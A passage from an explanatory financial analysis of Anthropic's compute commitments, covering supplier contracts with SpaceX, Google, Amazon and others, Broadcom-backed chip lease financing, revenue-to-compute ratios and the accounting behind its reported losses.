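That argument has since weakened. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, more than the US government did. SpaceX's filing mentions only a "Customer B", which an unnamed person told Bloomberg was Anthropic. A company will hesitate to drop a customer that supplies a third of its revenue. But SpaceX already has at least one other large buyer, Google, which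 rents computing from it for about $920 million a month.

The SpaceX contract protects Anthropic against having too much compute but does little to guarantee that it will have enough. Anthropic can leave if AI chips are plentiful in 2027, but if they are scarce, SpaceX can give notice, or threaten to, and ask for a higher price.

### AMD and the smaller suppliers

AMD, a rival of Nvidia, agreed to supply computing capacity that Anthropic expected to be worth more than $20 billion and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. Reuters did not report the deal's dates, capacity in gigawatts or exit terms. If AMD buys all $5 billion, its investment would equal up to a quarter of its expected sales from the deal, so AMD would in effect be funding part of Anthropic's bill.

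Little is also known about how Anthropic could leave its contracts with Nscale and Lambda. The more immediate danger may be that one of these suppliers fails. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of each supply contract with the supplier's own revenue. For Nscale, that yearly value is about 23 times revenue, so the company must become far larger to deliver what it has sold. It will need to borrow to do so, and Musk has argued that lenders have almost stopped funding companies that depend entirely on AI data centres. He had an interest in saying so, because he was presenting SpaceX as the safer choice.

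The same comparison includes Akamai, a US company that delivers websites and video and sells cloud services. Anthropic does not name this supplier in its prospectus, but Akamai disclosed the contract in its own filings. Anthropic committed to pay Akamai about $11.6 billion over seven years, or about $1.66 billion a year, which equals 39% of Akamai's revenue.

### Suppliers that are also owners and rivals

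Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and rivals, and they also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Anthropic warned in the September draft that this mix of roles gives the three companies incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

Google's interests would conflict if a chip shortage left it with enough new TPUs for either Claude or its own model, Gemini, but not both. Renting them to Anthropic would bring in money and support the value of Google's Anthropic shares, while keeping them would let Gemini answer faster or serve more people, perhaps including some who would otherwise have paid for Claude. Forlini reports that Anthropic wrote in its public S-1 that such suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google already rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which suggests that it has less than it wants.

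A company that runs Claude in its data centres can also see roughly how much computing Anthropic buys and when its needs grow. Anthropic warned that suppliers could use this information to plan how to compete with it.

Denying Anthropic chips, however, would damage one of Amazon's most valuable investments. On September 30 Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) at $238.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. The cloud contract matters much less to Amazon, since a year of it equals about 1.5% of the company's revenue. A year of Anthropic's contract with Microsoft equals 2.1% of Microsoft's revenue, and the figure for Google's parent, Alphabet, is 4.1%.

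Anthropic's strategic partners don't get much formal control from their shares, which are mainly non-voting stock, according to the cover of Anthropic's S-1. Anthropic's agreements also cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own cap. The partners' influence comes from the supply contracts and from further financing, some of which depends on Anthropic meeting certain conditions.

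Broadcom has the same conflict on a smaller scale, because it both supplies the chips and lends money for the rent. Anthropic described "potential conflicts of interest" in this arrangement and warned that Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could affect how much compute Anthropic gets.

In the September draft, Anthropic warns that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" by suppliers. Termination is mainly a risk with SpaceX. Any supplier could curtail compute by delivering late or putting its own products first, and a breach claim against Amazon or Google might take months while Claude's customers waited. Repricing is the hardest risk to judge from outside because Anthropic has blacked out or withheld most of its prices. The risk is clearest for the 2028 to 2031 TPU capacity, which Anthropic has agreed to buy before knowing the full price.

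## Who pays for the chips and data centres before Anthropic does?

Anthropic pays for its leased chips over five years. Investment funds, insurers and banks, rather than Anthropic or Broadcom, provide most of the cash to buy them before the first rent arrives. They do so partly because Anthropic has signed a lease, and partly because Broadcom or Google has promised to cover some of their losses if Anthropic stops paying.

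*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, an August 2026 case study by the research group Epoch AI, traces nearly $50 billion of this borrowing, about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for data centres. Anthropic could not have bought the equipment out of its own sales. When it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualized revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) was less than $9 billion.

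### How a lease becomes a loan

The forecasting firm leases its second computer for $1,000 a month over five years. The finance company that buys the machine may not have the cash either, so it borrows against the signed lease. Lenders accept a lower interest rate when the rent seems more likely to be paid, which lets the finance company borrow more against the same lease. At 5.75% interest, a lender will advance about $52,000 against the sixty payments, compared with about $48,700 at 8.5%.

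Anthropic's chips follow the same steps:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than 1 gigawatt of TPU racks, which are cabinets full of chips, for five years.
2. A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for this one transaction, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors on the strength of that lease.
3. The SPV buys the racks and owns them.
4. Anthropic pays rent to the SPV, which uses it to pay interest and repay the debt.

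Funds managed by Apollo, a large investment firm, led the lenders, which also included its rival Blackstone and a group of global banks. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, cites press reports of a further $800 million or so of equity in the SPV. That equity would absorb losses before any lender did.

The SPV draws the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, and expects to have drawn around $24 billion by summer 2027. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that some investors declined to take part because they can earn less on money that hasn't been drawn yet.

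Anthropic has not published the rent. Repaying the full $34.5 billion in equal monthly payments over five years, at about 6% interest, would cost roughly $8 billion a year.

The lenders do not all take the same risk. The SPV divided its debt into three slices, or tranches:

| Tranche | Size | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Covered by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
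| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom's backstop is a promise to cover lenders' losses, up to a limit, if the main payer defaults. It lends none of the $30 billion itself. Broadcom earns money when the racks sell, so it has a reason to make them easier to finance.

The gap between 5.75% and 8.5% seems to reflect both that promise and the A2 lenders' right to be repaid before the B lenders. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 percentage points as the most the backstop could be worth to investors. On $24 billion, that comes to $660 million a year once the SPV has drawn the whole tranche.

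Even that ceiling is uncertain. If Broadcom took over the lease after a default, the SPV would keep receiving rent, which would presumably benefit the B lenders too, so their 8.5% may already reflect some help from Broadcom. Raising $4.5 billion from investors who will accept Anthropic's risk is also much easier than raising $34.5 billion. Without a backstop, the last lenders needed might have asked for well over 8.5% or refused to lend. The B tranche does show that some investors would lend largely on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the racks.

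The $34.5 billion is the SPV's debt and does not appear among Anthropic's own loans. Anthropic still records the rent it owes as a debt, as the forecasting firm did with its leased computer. Anthropic would also record the SPV's borrowing only if accounting rules treated it as controlling the SPV.

### If Anthropic stops paying

After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The sale money goes first to the A1 and A2 lenders. If it doesn't cover what they are owed, Broadcom pays the shortfall, up to its limit. The B lenders get only the sale money left after the A1 and A2 lenders have been repaid.

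Press reports in the spring put Broadcom's limit at $30 billion to $31 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found the actual figure, $29 billion, in Broadcom's quarterly report from June, where Broadcom refers to Anthropic only as "a customer".

The table shows a harsh case in which the SPV still owes the full $34.5 billion. It excludes unpaid interest, legal costs and the equity.

| The racks sell for | A1 and A2 lenders (owed $30 billion) receive from the sale | Broadcom adds | B lenders (owed $4.5 billion) receive |
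|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion | Nothing |
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $29 billion | Nothing |

The A lenders lose money only in the last row, and the loss there is just $0.5 billion. For them, the deal is close to a loan to Broadcom. The B lenders depend on Anthropic and on the price of used TPUs.

Nobody outside the deal knows that resale price, and Cape Fear Advisors found none disclosed in any of the companies' filings. The debt shrinks each time Anthropic pays rent, but the chips also lose value as they age, so the lenders' safety depends on whether the debt falls faster than the chips' value. If Anthropic defaults, it will probably be when demand for AI computing is weak and used chips sell for little.

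If Broadcom took over the lease, it would avoid a forced sale, but it would owe the rent and need another tenant who could use TPUs. Anthropic would have lost machines it needs to serve customers, which would make it harder to pay its other suppliers.

### The data centres

The racks need buildings with a lot of electricity, and Anthropic gets these from Fluidstack, which runs data centres for AI companies. A developer contributes a site, permits and a power connection. A separate project company borrows the money for construction, owns the finished building and rents it to Fluidstack. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays the project company, and the project company repays the lenders.

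Epoch AI identifies five such projects. The megawatts measure the power available to the computers themselves.

| Project | Developer | Power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
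| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

Together they have borrowed about $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The chips cost roughly three times as much for the same power. (The wide range in the last column need not mean that some buildings cost more, since developers may also put in different amounts of their own money.)

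Google covers only part of the possible losses on the data centres, on terms that vary by project. At Lake Mariner, if Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or fund a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

Google's promise to back the rent at Lake Mariner takes effect for each building only when that building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf's commitment to fund completion, and an unfinished building earns no rent. A late rack, by contrast, delays only one stage of a loan. This difference probably helps explain why the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 chip tranche.

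Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options, so Fluidstack or Google could still owe rent there after the first chip leases end.

Anthropic has since leased a data centre directly, rather than through Fluidstack. In July, TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky, worth about $19 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives the site's capacity as roughly 401 megawatts, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. TeraWulf said it expected a company with an investment-grade rating to support the lease payments, but did not name the company.

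### Credit from the suppliers

Broadcom has also agreed to finance Anthropic directly with up to $42 billion, Google with up to $20 billion and Amazon with up to $15 billion. The conditions on this financing make it less useful than cash.

Broadcom's $42 billion lets Anthropic postpone rent. When a quarterly fee for the leased equipment falls due, Anthropic can issue Broadcom a note, which is a written promise to pay later. Rijo, who read the contract, reports an interest rate of 9%, or 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. The interest is added to the debt each quarter instead of being paid, so it accrues interest too. Over five years, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to $1.56 billion at the normal rate and $1.9 billion at the higher one.

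Broadcom can bring in a financing partner, and the notes can convert into Anthropic shares. KSL reports that Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April and may have to add more. Anthropic told investors that it did not expect to issue any notes before its listing. At 9%, the arrangement makes most sense as a reserve for a bad year, although a default on the lease could stop Anthropic from using it.

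Google's money has a similar weakness. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares under an agreement from March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more through December 2030. Zinner explains that access depends on conditions in certain compute agreements and on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. Anthropic says it has exceeded such revenue targets so far, and it had drawn nothing by June 30. If its revenue fell short, Google could defer the funding tied to those targets. The amount also drops by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the public offering. (In June, Fortune (2026) had put the part of Google's commitment that depended on milestones at $30 billion. The later accounts do not explain the difference.)

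Amazon pays its $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. Because Amazon pays as the business between the two companies grows, the money helps Anthropic expand but would do little for it in a slump. In exchange, Amazon will receive shares up to its ownership cap and interest-free notes for the rest.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans that could not convert into shares because of the cap. When these fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Anthropic would then repay no cash, but it would receive that much less from Amazon.

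### Will lenders keep lending?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. Investors committed nearly $50 billion to a programme that Anthropic had announced when it was much smaller, and they arranged much of the financing before its revenue rose sharply. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $47 billion. Epoch AI argues that if lenders would back the smaller company, they should be willing to finance much larger projects as AI developers grow. It also expects later deals to become larger and cheaper if the first ones perform well.

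Later deals were larger. In August, The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* cited a Bloomberg report of talks that could bring the total to $100 billion. In late October the lenders, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone, settled on $63 billion, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

An SPV again borrows the money, buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, 董's Chinese digest of reports by The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, lists about $42 billion of senior loans with Broadcom's support and about $18 billion of riskier debt without it, half of that from Blackstone. These rounded figures leave about $3 billion of the $63 billion total unexplained. Broadcom supported 87% of the debt in the first deal and about two thirds in this one. The amount that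 investors lent without its support rose from $4.5 billion to $18 billion, which is good evidence for Epoch AI's view.

It is doubtful that the financing became cheaper. Some of the banks considered pulling out in the weeks before signing, because interest rates had risen and they thought they would be paid too little for the risk. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, spent the last weekend negotiating with them and agreed to higher rates and stronger protection against losses. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will pay any shortfall between the sale value of the racks and 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount. With $40 billion outstanding, for example, Broadcom would guarantee $29 billion. If the racks sold for $12 billion, it would owe $17 billion. Broadcom considers such a payment unlikely.

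Other borrowers found it harder to raise money. Morgan Stanley roughly doubled the yield it offered on about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by Lambda, one of Anthropic's cloud suppliers, but still found few buyers. Some banks sold AI loans at a discount to make room for new ones. The Journal also reported that Apollo had not finished reselling the debt from the first Anthropic deal, which Apollo denied.

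In the November 2 amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic added a warning that some suppliers rely on outside financing or credit support. If either becomes unavailable or more expensive, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", according to the risk factor quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing. If Lambda fails to secure the lease on a facility, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the company ends. Financing is also one of the conditions in AMD's contract.

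If a supplier cannot borrow, Anthropic may well owe less, but it would be short of computing power, and replacing it could be expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. It plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity, some of which depends on its partners' ability to borrow.

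This kind of trouble would mostly come after 2027. Of the $213.8 billion in commitments that are conditional or can be terminated, Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion by the end of September 2027. So Epoch AI could be right about the immediate limit and the November warning could still be right about 2028.

When Broadcom (2026) announced the first deal in June, it described the deal as the start of a platform that would support more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. At that deal's price, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost up to $700 billion. By comparison, all AI-related financing worldwide in 2026 had passed $455 billion by late October.

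The banks behind the $63 billion deal hope to sell about $21 billion of their loans to bond investors in the first quarter of 2027. They have promised to cap the interest rate, so if market rates rise much before then, they will have to sell at a loss or keep the loans, which would leave them less room to lend for the next project.

### Is the money going in a circle?

Critics call these arrangements circular financing, meaning that a supplier funds its own customer. Suppose a computer dealer lends the forecasting firm $50,000, and the firm uses it to buy a computer from the dealer. The dealer reports a $50,000 sale, but no money has come in from outside. If the firm can't sell its forecasts, the dealer is left with an unpaid loan, and the sale should not have counted as evidence of demand.

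Some of Anthropic's suppliers also help finance it. Broadcom accepts notes in place of rent on its own equipment, and Amazon's funding grows with the capacity it supplies. Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, describe the backstop for the first chip deal as a risky attempt to raise demand for Broadcom's chips. They write that Nvidia has used similar methods but has much more money.

The reply is that suppliers provide too little of the money to explain Anthropic's spending. The three credit lines total $77 billion, less than 9% of the $900.9 billion in commitments. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its public S-1 and held $131 billion, so it has spent little of its investors' money. The recent investments by Google and Amazon, Amazon's earlier loans and the sums that Microsoft and Nvidia promised in late 2025 total about $38 billion, a little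 over a quarter of what Anthropic raised, though this omits Google's earlier investments. Most of the rest must have come from investors that don't sell chips or cloud services.

Broadcom is lending at 9%, more than the 8.5% that outside investors accepted on the B tranche, and it can also gain from converting the notes into shares.

Anthropic's sales are the better test of demand, since its customers' money must eventually pay for the computing it rents. Those customers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the published accounts do not separate their purchases from everyone else's. Still, Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in half a year is stronger evidence of demand than the dealer in the example has, which is only the borrower's word that anyone wants forecasts.

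The charge is stronger when it concerns risk. Outside lenders supplied the $34.5 billion, but Broadcom would have to repay most of it if both Anthropic's rent and the racks' resale value collapsed. KSL quotes Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild & Co, who sees "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would lose money under both backstops and on any notes it held. It would also lose a customer that is likely to be its largest for computing in 2027. Lenders value Broadcom's promise because Broadcom has other sources of income, but each new deal of this kind ties more of its income to Anthropic.

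## Does Anthropic earn more than it spends on compute today?

The lenders behind Anthropic's chips are relying on its customers to pay for the chips in the end, and those customers already pay Anthropic more than it spends on compute. From July to September 2026, it took in $16.956 billion and spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure, or $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of that spending. Salaries and other costs more than used up the rest, so Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which is its loss before interest, taxes and changes in the value of its debts.

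### Seven quarters of revenue and compute

The revenue-to-compute ratio is revenue divided by compute cost in the same period. At a ratio of 1, revenue covers compute but leaves nothing for other expenses, such as salaries. Forlini reports that Anthropic uses this ratio in its S-1 and wants to keep improving it.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
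| Q1 2025 | $0.376 billion | – | About $0.94 billion | 0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.787 billion | 109% | About $1.39 billion | 0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | 76% | $2.05 billion | 0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | About $2.9 billion | 0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | 132% | About $3.4 billion | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | 144% | About $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | 47% | $9.863 billion | 1.72 |

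The 2026 revenue figures come from the November 2 amendment, as reported by Rijo and in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Parekh took the figures for early 2025 from the October 26 version. Several other entries are differences between published totals. For the second quarter of 2026, dividing the rounded figures, $11.6 billion by $5.6 billion, gives 2.07, while Sacra's ratio is 2.08. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited.

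In 2025 as a whole, Anthropic earned $4.6 billion and spent $7.3 billion on compute, or $0.63 of revenue for every dollar of compute. The ratio was much lower in 2023. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts compute spending that year at $433 million. Revenue was $41 million, less than $0.10 for every dollar of compute. Compute spending then grew about fourfold a year and revenue about tenfold, and revenue overtook compute spending in the first quarter of 2026.

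Revenue grew by 47%, or $5.4 billion, in the third quarter, compared with 144%, or $6.8 billion, in the second. The Straits Times links the slowdown to competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic went through a bad period, when customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that summer is a weak season. Price cuts contributed too. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that they reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, equal to about a ninth of the quarter's increase.

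One slow quarter is weak evidence about the next. Growth also fell to 48% at the end of 2025, just before the two fastest quarters in the table. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Sacra's estimates are less encouraging, with annualized revenue rising 23% in roughly three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

### Why the ratio rose and then fell

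Anthropic's compute cost twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later. Zinner reports that Anthropic attributes the drop to revenue growing faster than the cost of the capacity it had committed to in advance.

The forecasting firm can do the same on a small scale. It pays $1,000 a month for its leased computer whether ten farmers call or a hundred. If monthly sales rise from $500 to $2,000 and the computer can handle all the work, the ratio goes from 0.5 to 2. The improvement stops when the computer is full and the firm has to find another machine to serve more farmers. If it needs one this week, it will have to accept the going price.

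Anthropic seems to have reached that point over the summer, when it spent $5.0 billion on more expensive short-term compute, just over half of its total compute spending.

Short-term capacity costs more partly because the supplier takes the risk that its machines will sit idle. A finance company that leases out a computer for five years at $1,000 a month can count on $12,000 a year. If it rents the computer out month by month and expects to find a customer for only eight months of the year, it must charge $1,500 a month to collect the same amount. It will also find it harder to borrow against rent that could stop next month. And when chips are scarce, a supplier with spare machines can charge a customer in a hurry more than it needs to cover its costs.

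Adding the whole $5.0 billion of short-term compute to the second-quarter bill would overstate the increase, since total compute spending rose by only $4.3 billion between the two quarters. Without the short-term contracts, the third-quarter bill would have been $4.9 billion, less than the whole second-quarter bill. Since Anthropic's long-term commitments were growing, it probably had some short-term compute in the second quarter too. SpaceX may well be the main short-term supplier, since its contract has a 90-day notice period and its original price comes to $3.75 billion over a full quarter. But the contract can also run until 2029, so Anthropic may not count it as short-term.

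In the passages Rijo quotes, Anthropic does not give a percentage for the effect of the higher price, but a few trial values show the range.

| If short-term compute cost this much more | The same compute at multi-year prices | Third-quarter ratio | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $4.0 billion | 1.91 | $0.4 billion profit |
| 50% | $3.3 billion | 2.07 | $1.1 billion profit |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | 2.30 | $1.9 billion profit |

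A price premium of about 50% would explain the entire fall in the ratio. If the premium was smaller, Anthropic must also have used more compute for each dollar of sales, either because it cut prices or because it did more research. The outlook for 2027 depends on the cause, because Anthropic can remove a premium by moving the work to long-term contracts, but cheaper capacity would help less if rivals keep forcing its prices down.

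Although the ratio fell, the revenue left after compute costs rose from about $6.0 billion in the second quarter to about $7.1 billion in the third, which gave Anthropic more money for its other costs. But each additional dollar of compute brought in only about $1.26 of additional revenue in the third quarter, compared with more than $3 in the second.

### How much of the compute serves customers?

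The ratio combines the compute used to serve customers with the compute used to develop new models. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier. If all of that was compute, it made up 27% of the $8.945 billion total. The true share is probably a little lower, because this figure usually includes other expenses, such as payment fees.

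Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for "computing and infrastructure costs" in research and development. That description can't be right, because $9.7 billion is more than Anthropic spent on compute in total. The figure is more likely the whole research budget, including researchers' pay. Subtracting the cost of serving customers from total compute leaves about $6.5 billion, most of which presumably went to research.

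| First half of the year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.163 billion | $16.286 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | About $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| All other compute | About $1.3 billion | About $6.5 billion |
| Serving cost per dollar of revenue | $0.88 | $0.15 |
| Other compute per dollar of revenue | $1.13 | $0.40 |

For every $1 of revenue, Anthropic spent 88 cents on serving customers in early 2025 and 15 cents a year later. The later figure leaves a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, of about 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Sacra lists ways a company like Anthropic can lower that cost, including more efficient models, fuller use of its chips, and storing text that customers send repeatedly so the model doesn't have to process it again.

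The margin is good evidence that Anthropic takes in more from answering customers than it spends on computing the answers, contrary to a common suspicion that its losses grow with sales. At 15 cents on the dollar, additional customers help pay for Anthropic's other expenses. But the same chips can train a model at night and answer customers by day, so the 15-cent figure depends partly on how Anthropic divides the cost of shared or idle machines between the two jobs. A different division would change the margin but not the revenue-to-compute ratio, which includes the cost of every chip.

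Anthropic probably couldn't keep its customers if it stopped developing new models, so an 85% gross margin is unlikely to be a fair guide to its profit. Sacra notes that many businesses use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them when a new model comes out. Mowshowitz's account of the third quarter suggests what happens when customers prefer a rival's models. Research compute is a cost of keeping next year's revenue, even though it isn't used to answer customers' questions this year. The ratio of 1.72 is therefore more useful than the 85% margin for judging whether Anthropic can pay its computing bills.

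### From compute to the operating result

Anthropic can earn much more than it spends on compute and still lose money, as it did in the third quarter, because it also pays researchers, engineers and sales staff and has office, legal and marketing costs.

| For each dollar of revenue in 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Donation matching | No separate figure | No separate figure | $0.12 |
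| Other operating costs | $0.64 | $0.43 | $0.33 |
| Operating result | –$0.35 | +$0.08 | –$0.03 |

Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.67 billion in the first quarter and an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Its operating loss for the first half was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier. According to Parekh, the second-quarter profit was the first in the six quarters covered by Anthropic's October filing.

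Anthropic lost $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo's headline and the AFP story in The Straits Times both connect the loss with short-term compute. Anthropic also attributed it to a $2.0 billion charge for its donation matching programme, under which it adds to charitable gifts. The charge was non-cash, which probably means that Anthropic gives shares, and it was larger than the $1.5 billion swing from the second quarter's profit. Without it, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion while still paying full price for its short-term compute, so the headlines overstate the role of compute in the loss.

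Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out non-cash donations and the shares it gives employees as pay. By this measure it earned 19% of revenue in the second quarter and 15% in the third, or roughly $2.5 billion, according to Sacra. (In October, before the amendment, Mowshowitz had reported 11% for the third quarter, citing Bloomberg.) The adjusted margin makes quarters easier to compare because a single large donation charge can't distort it. But it overstates profit, since employees would presumably want more cash if they stopped receiving shares, and existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company each time Anthropic issues new shares.

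The ratio also leaves out the share that Anthropic's sales partners keep. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude, and resellers normally take part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100, the partner keeps $20 and the compute costs Anthropic $50. If Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a cost, its ratio is 2. If it records only the $80 it receives, its ratio is 1.6. Anthropic is left with $30 either way. Its ratio can therefore be compared with another company's only if both record such sales in the same way.

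Some of Anthropic's revenue may be at risk. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Anthropic would lose that revenue, between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of a total of $33.2 billion, if it fully enforced its rules. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue over the same nine months. Their share was down to 21% in the third quarter, so Anthropic was becoming less dependent on them.

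### Why Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was almost five times its revenue. Its operating loss made up less than 1% of that net loss. Nearly all the rest came from financial contracts that cost Anthropic more on paper when its shares rise in value.

Many of these contracts are convertible notes. Suppose an investor lends the forecasting firm $10,000 through a note that the investor can exchange for 1,000 shares. The shares are worth $10 each at the time, so the loan and the shares have the same value. The firm then makes an operating profit of $5,000 a year, and each year it must record the note at its current value:

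| End of year | Share price | Recorded value of the note | Effect on the accounts | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10,000 | None | $5,000 profit |
| 2 | $60 | $60,000 | $50,000 loss | $45,000 loss |
| 3 | $40 | $40,000 | $20,000 gain | $25,000 profit |

In year 2, investors think the firm's shares are worth six times as much as before, so it owes the noteholder something worth $60,000. It has to record the increase as a loss, even though it has performed no worse and pays out no cash. In year 3 the shares fall, and the firm reports its best result so far.

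The same thing happened to Anthropic on a much larger scale. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the resulting charge as $72.388 billion. It covers convertible notes, derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, here Anthropic's shares) and simple agreements for future equity, under which an investor pays now for shares that the company will issue later. Parekh's breakdown shows how the loss adds up:

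- The operating loss was $0.7 billion.
- The charge for notes and similar contracts was $72.4 billion.
- A further $8.8 billion of expense came from revaluing agreements to sell notes.
- Other items, probably interest on Anthropic's cash for the most part, must have brought in about $1.1 billion, because the first three add up to $81.9 billion and the net loss was $80.7 billion.

Changes in the value of notes and similar contracts also accounted for most of the third-quarter net loss, $21.9 billion of $23.3 billion. Over nine months, Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

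Mowshowitz treats the loss as an effect of the rising share price on notes that have in practice already turned into shares. That is right as far as cash is concerned, but the other shareholders still lose value. The investor in the example gets $60,000 of shares for $10,000, and the firm's other owners give up the difference because they now share the business with someone who paid much less than the current price. The $72.4 billion roughly measures what Anthropic's other shareholders gave up in this way. It doesn't affect whether the company can pay Google or Amazon, and Anthropic stops revaluing a note once it becomes shares.

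### Cash before the listing

Cash flow is a clearer measure than either kind of loss. Anthropic's operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period a year earlier. By the end of September, the total for the year had reached $6.6 billion, so the third quarter added $2.7 billion despite its operating loss. Non-cash charges for donations and employees' shares explain most of the difference, since adding them back to the operating result gives about $2.5 billion.

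On September 30, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, for a total of $131.9 billion, and could borrow another $14.8 billion from credit lines. According to Parekh's figures, $110.8 billion of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised came from financing in the first half of 2026. The large balance therefore mostly reflects recent fundraising and is only weak evidence that the company is cheap to run.

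The cash flow also predates several of the largest bills, including those from Microsoft and Broadcom. At full delivery, SpaceX's bill alone would be about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill at its third-quarter pace of $39.5 billion a year.

Anthropic now earns more than it spends on compute, but that could change as its commitments come due. According to EconoTimes, the November 10 amendment shows $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 30, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $67.8 billion. If revenue stopped growing and Anthropic spent only what it had already promised, the ratio of revenue to compute would fall from 1.72 to about 0.96.

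## How fast must revenue grow to meet the payments due by 2030?

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 21% a year from its third-quarter level just to equal the payments it has promised to make by the end of 2030. That would leave nothing for salaries or any other cost, so a more realistic minimum is about 48% a year. At that rate the payments would take 58% of revenue over the whole period, the share that compute took in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has grown much faster than this so far, and its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone. But it has to keep growing for more than four years, and its customers have promised it very little of that revenue.

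### When the payments fall due
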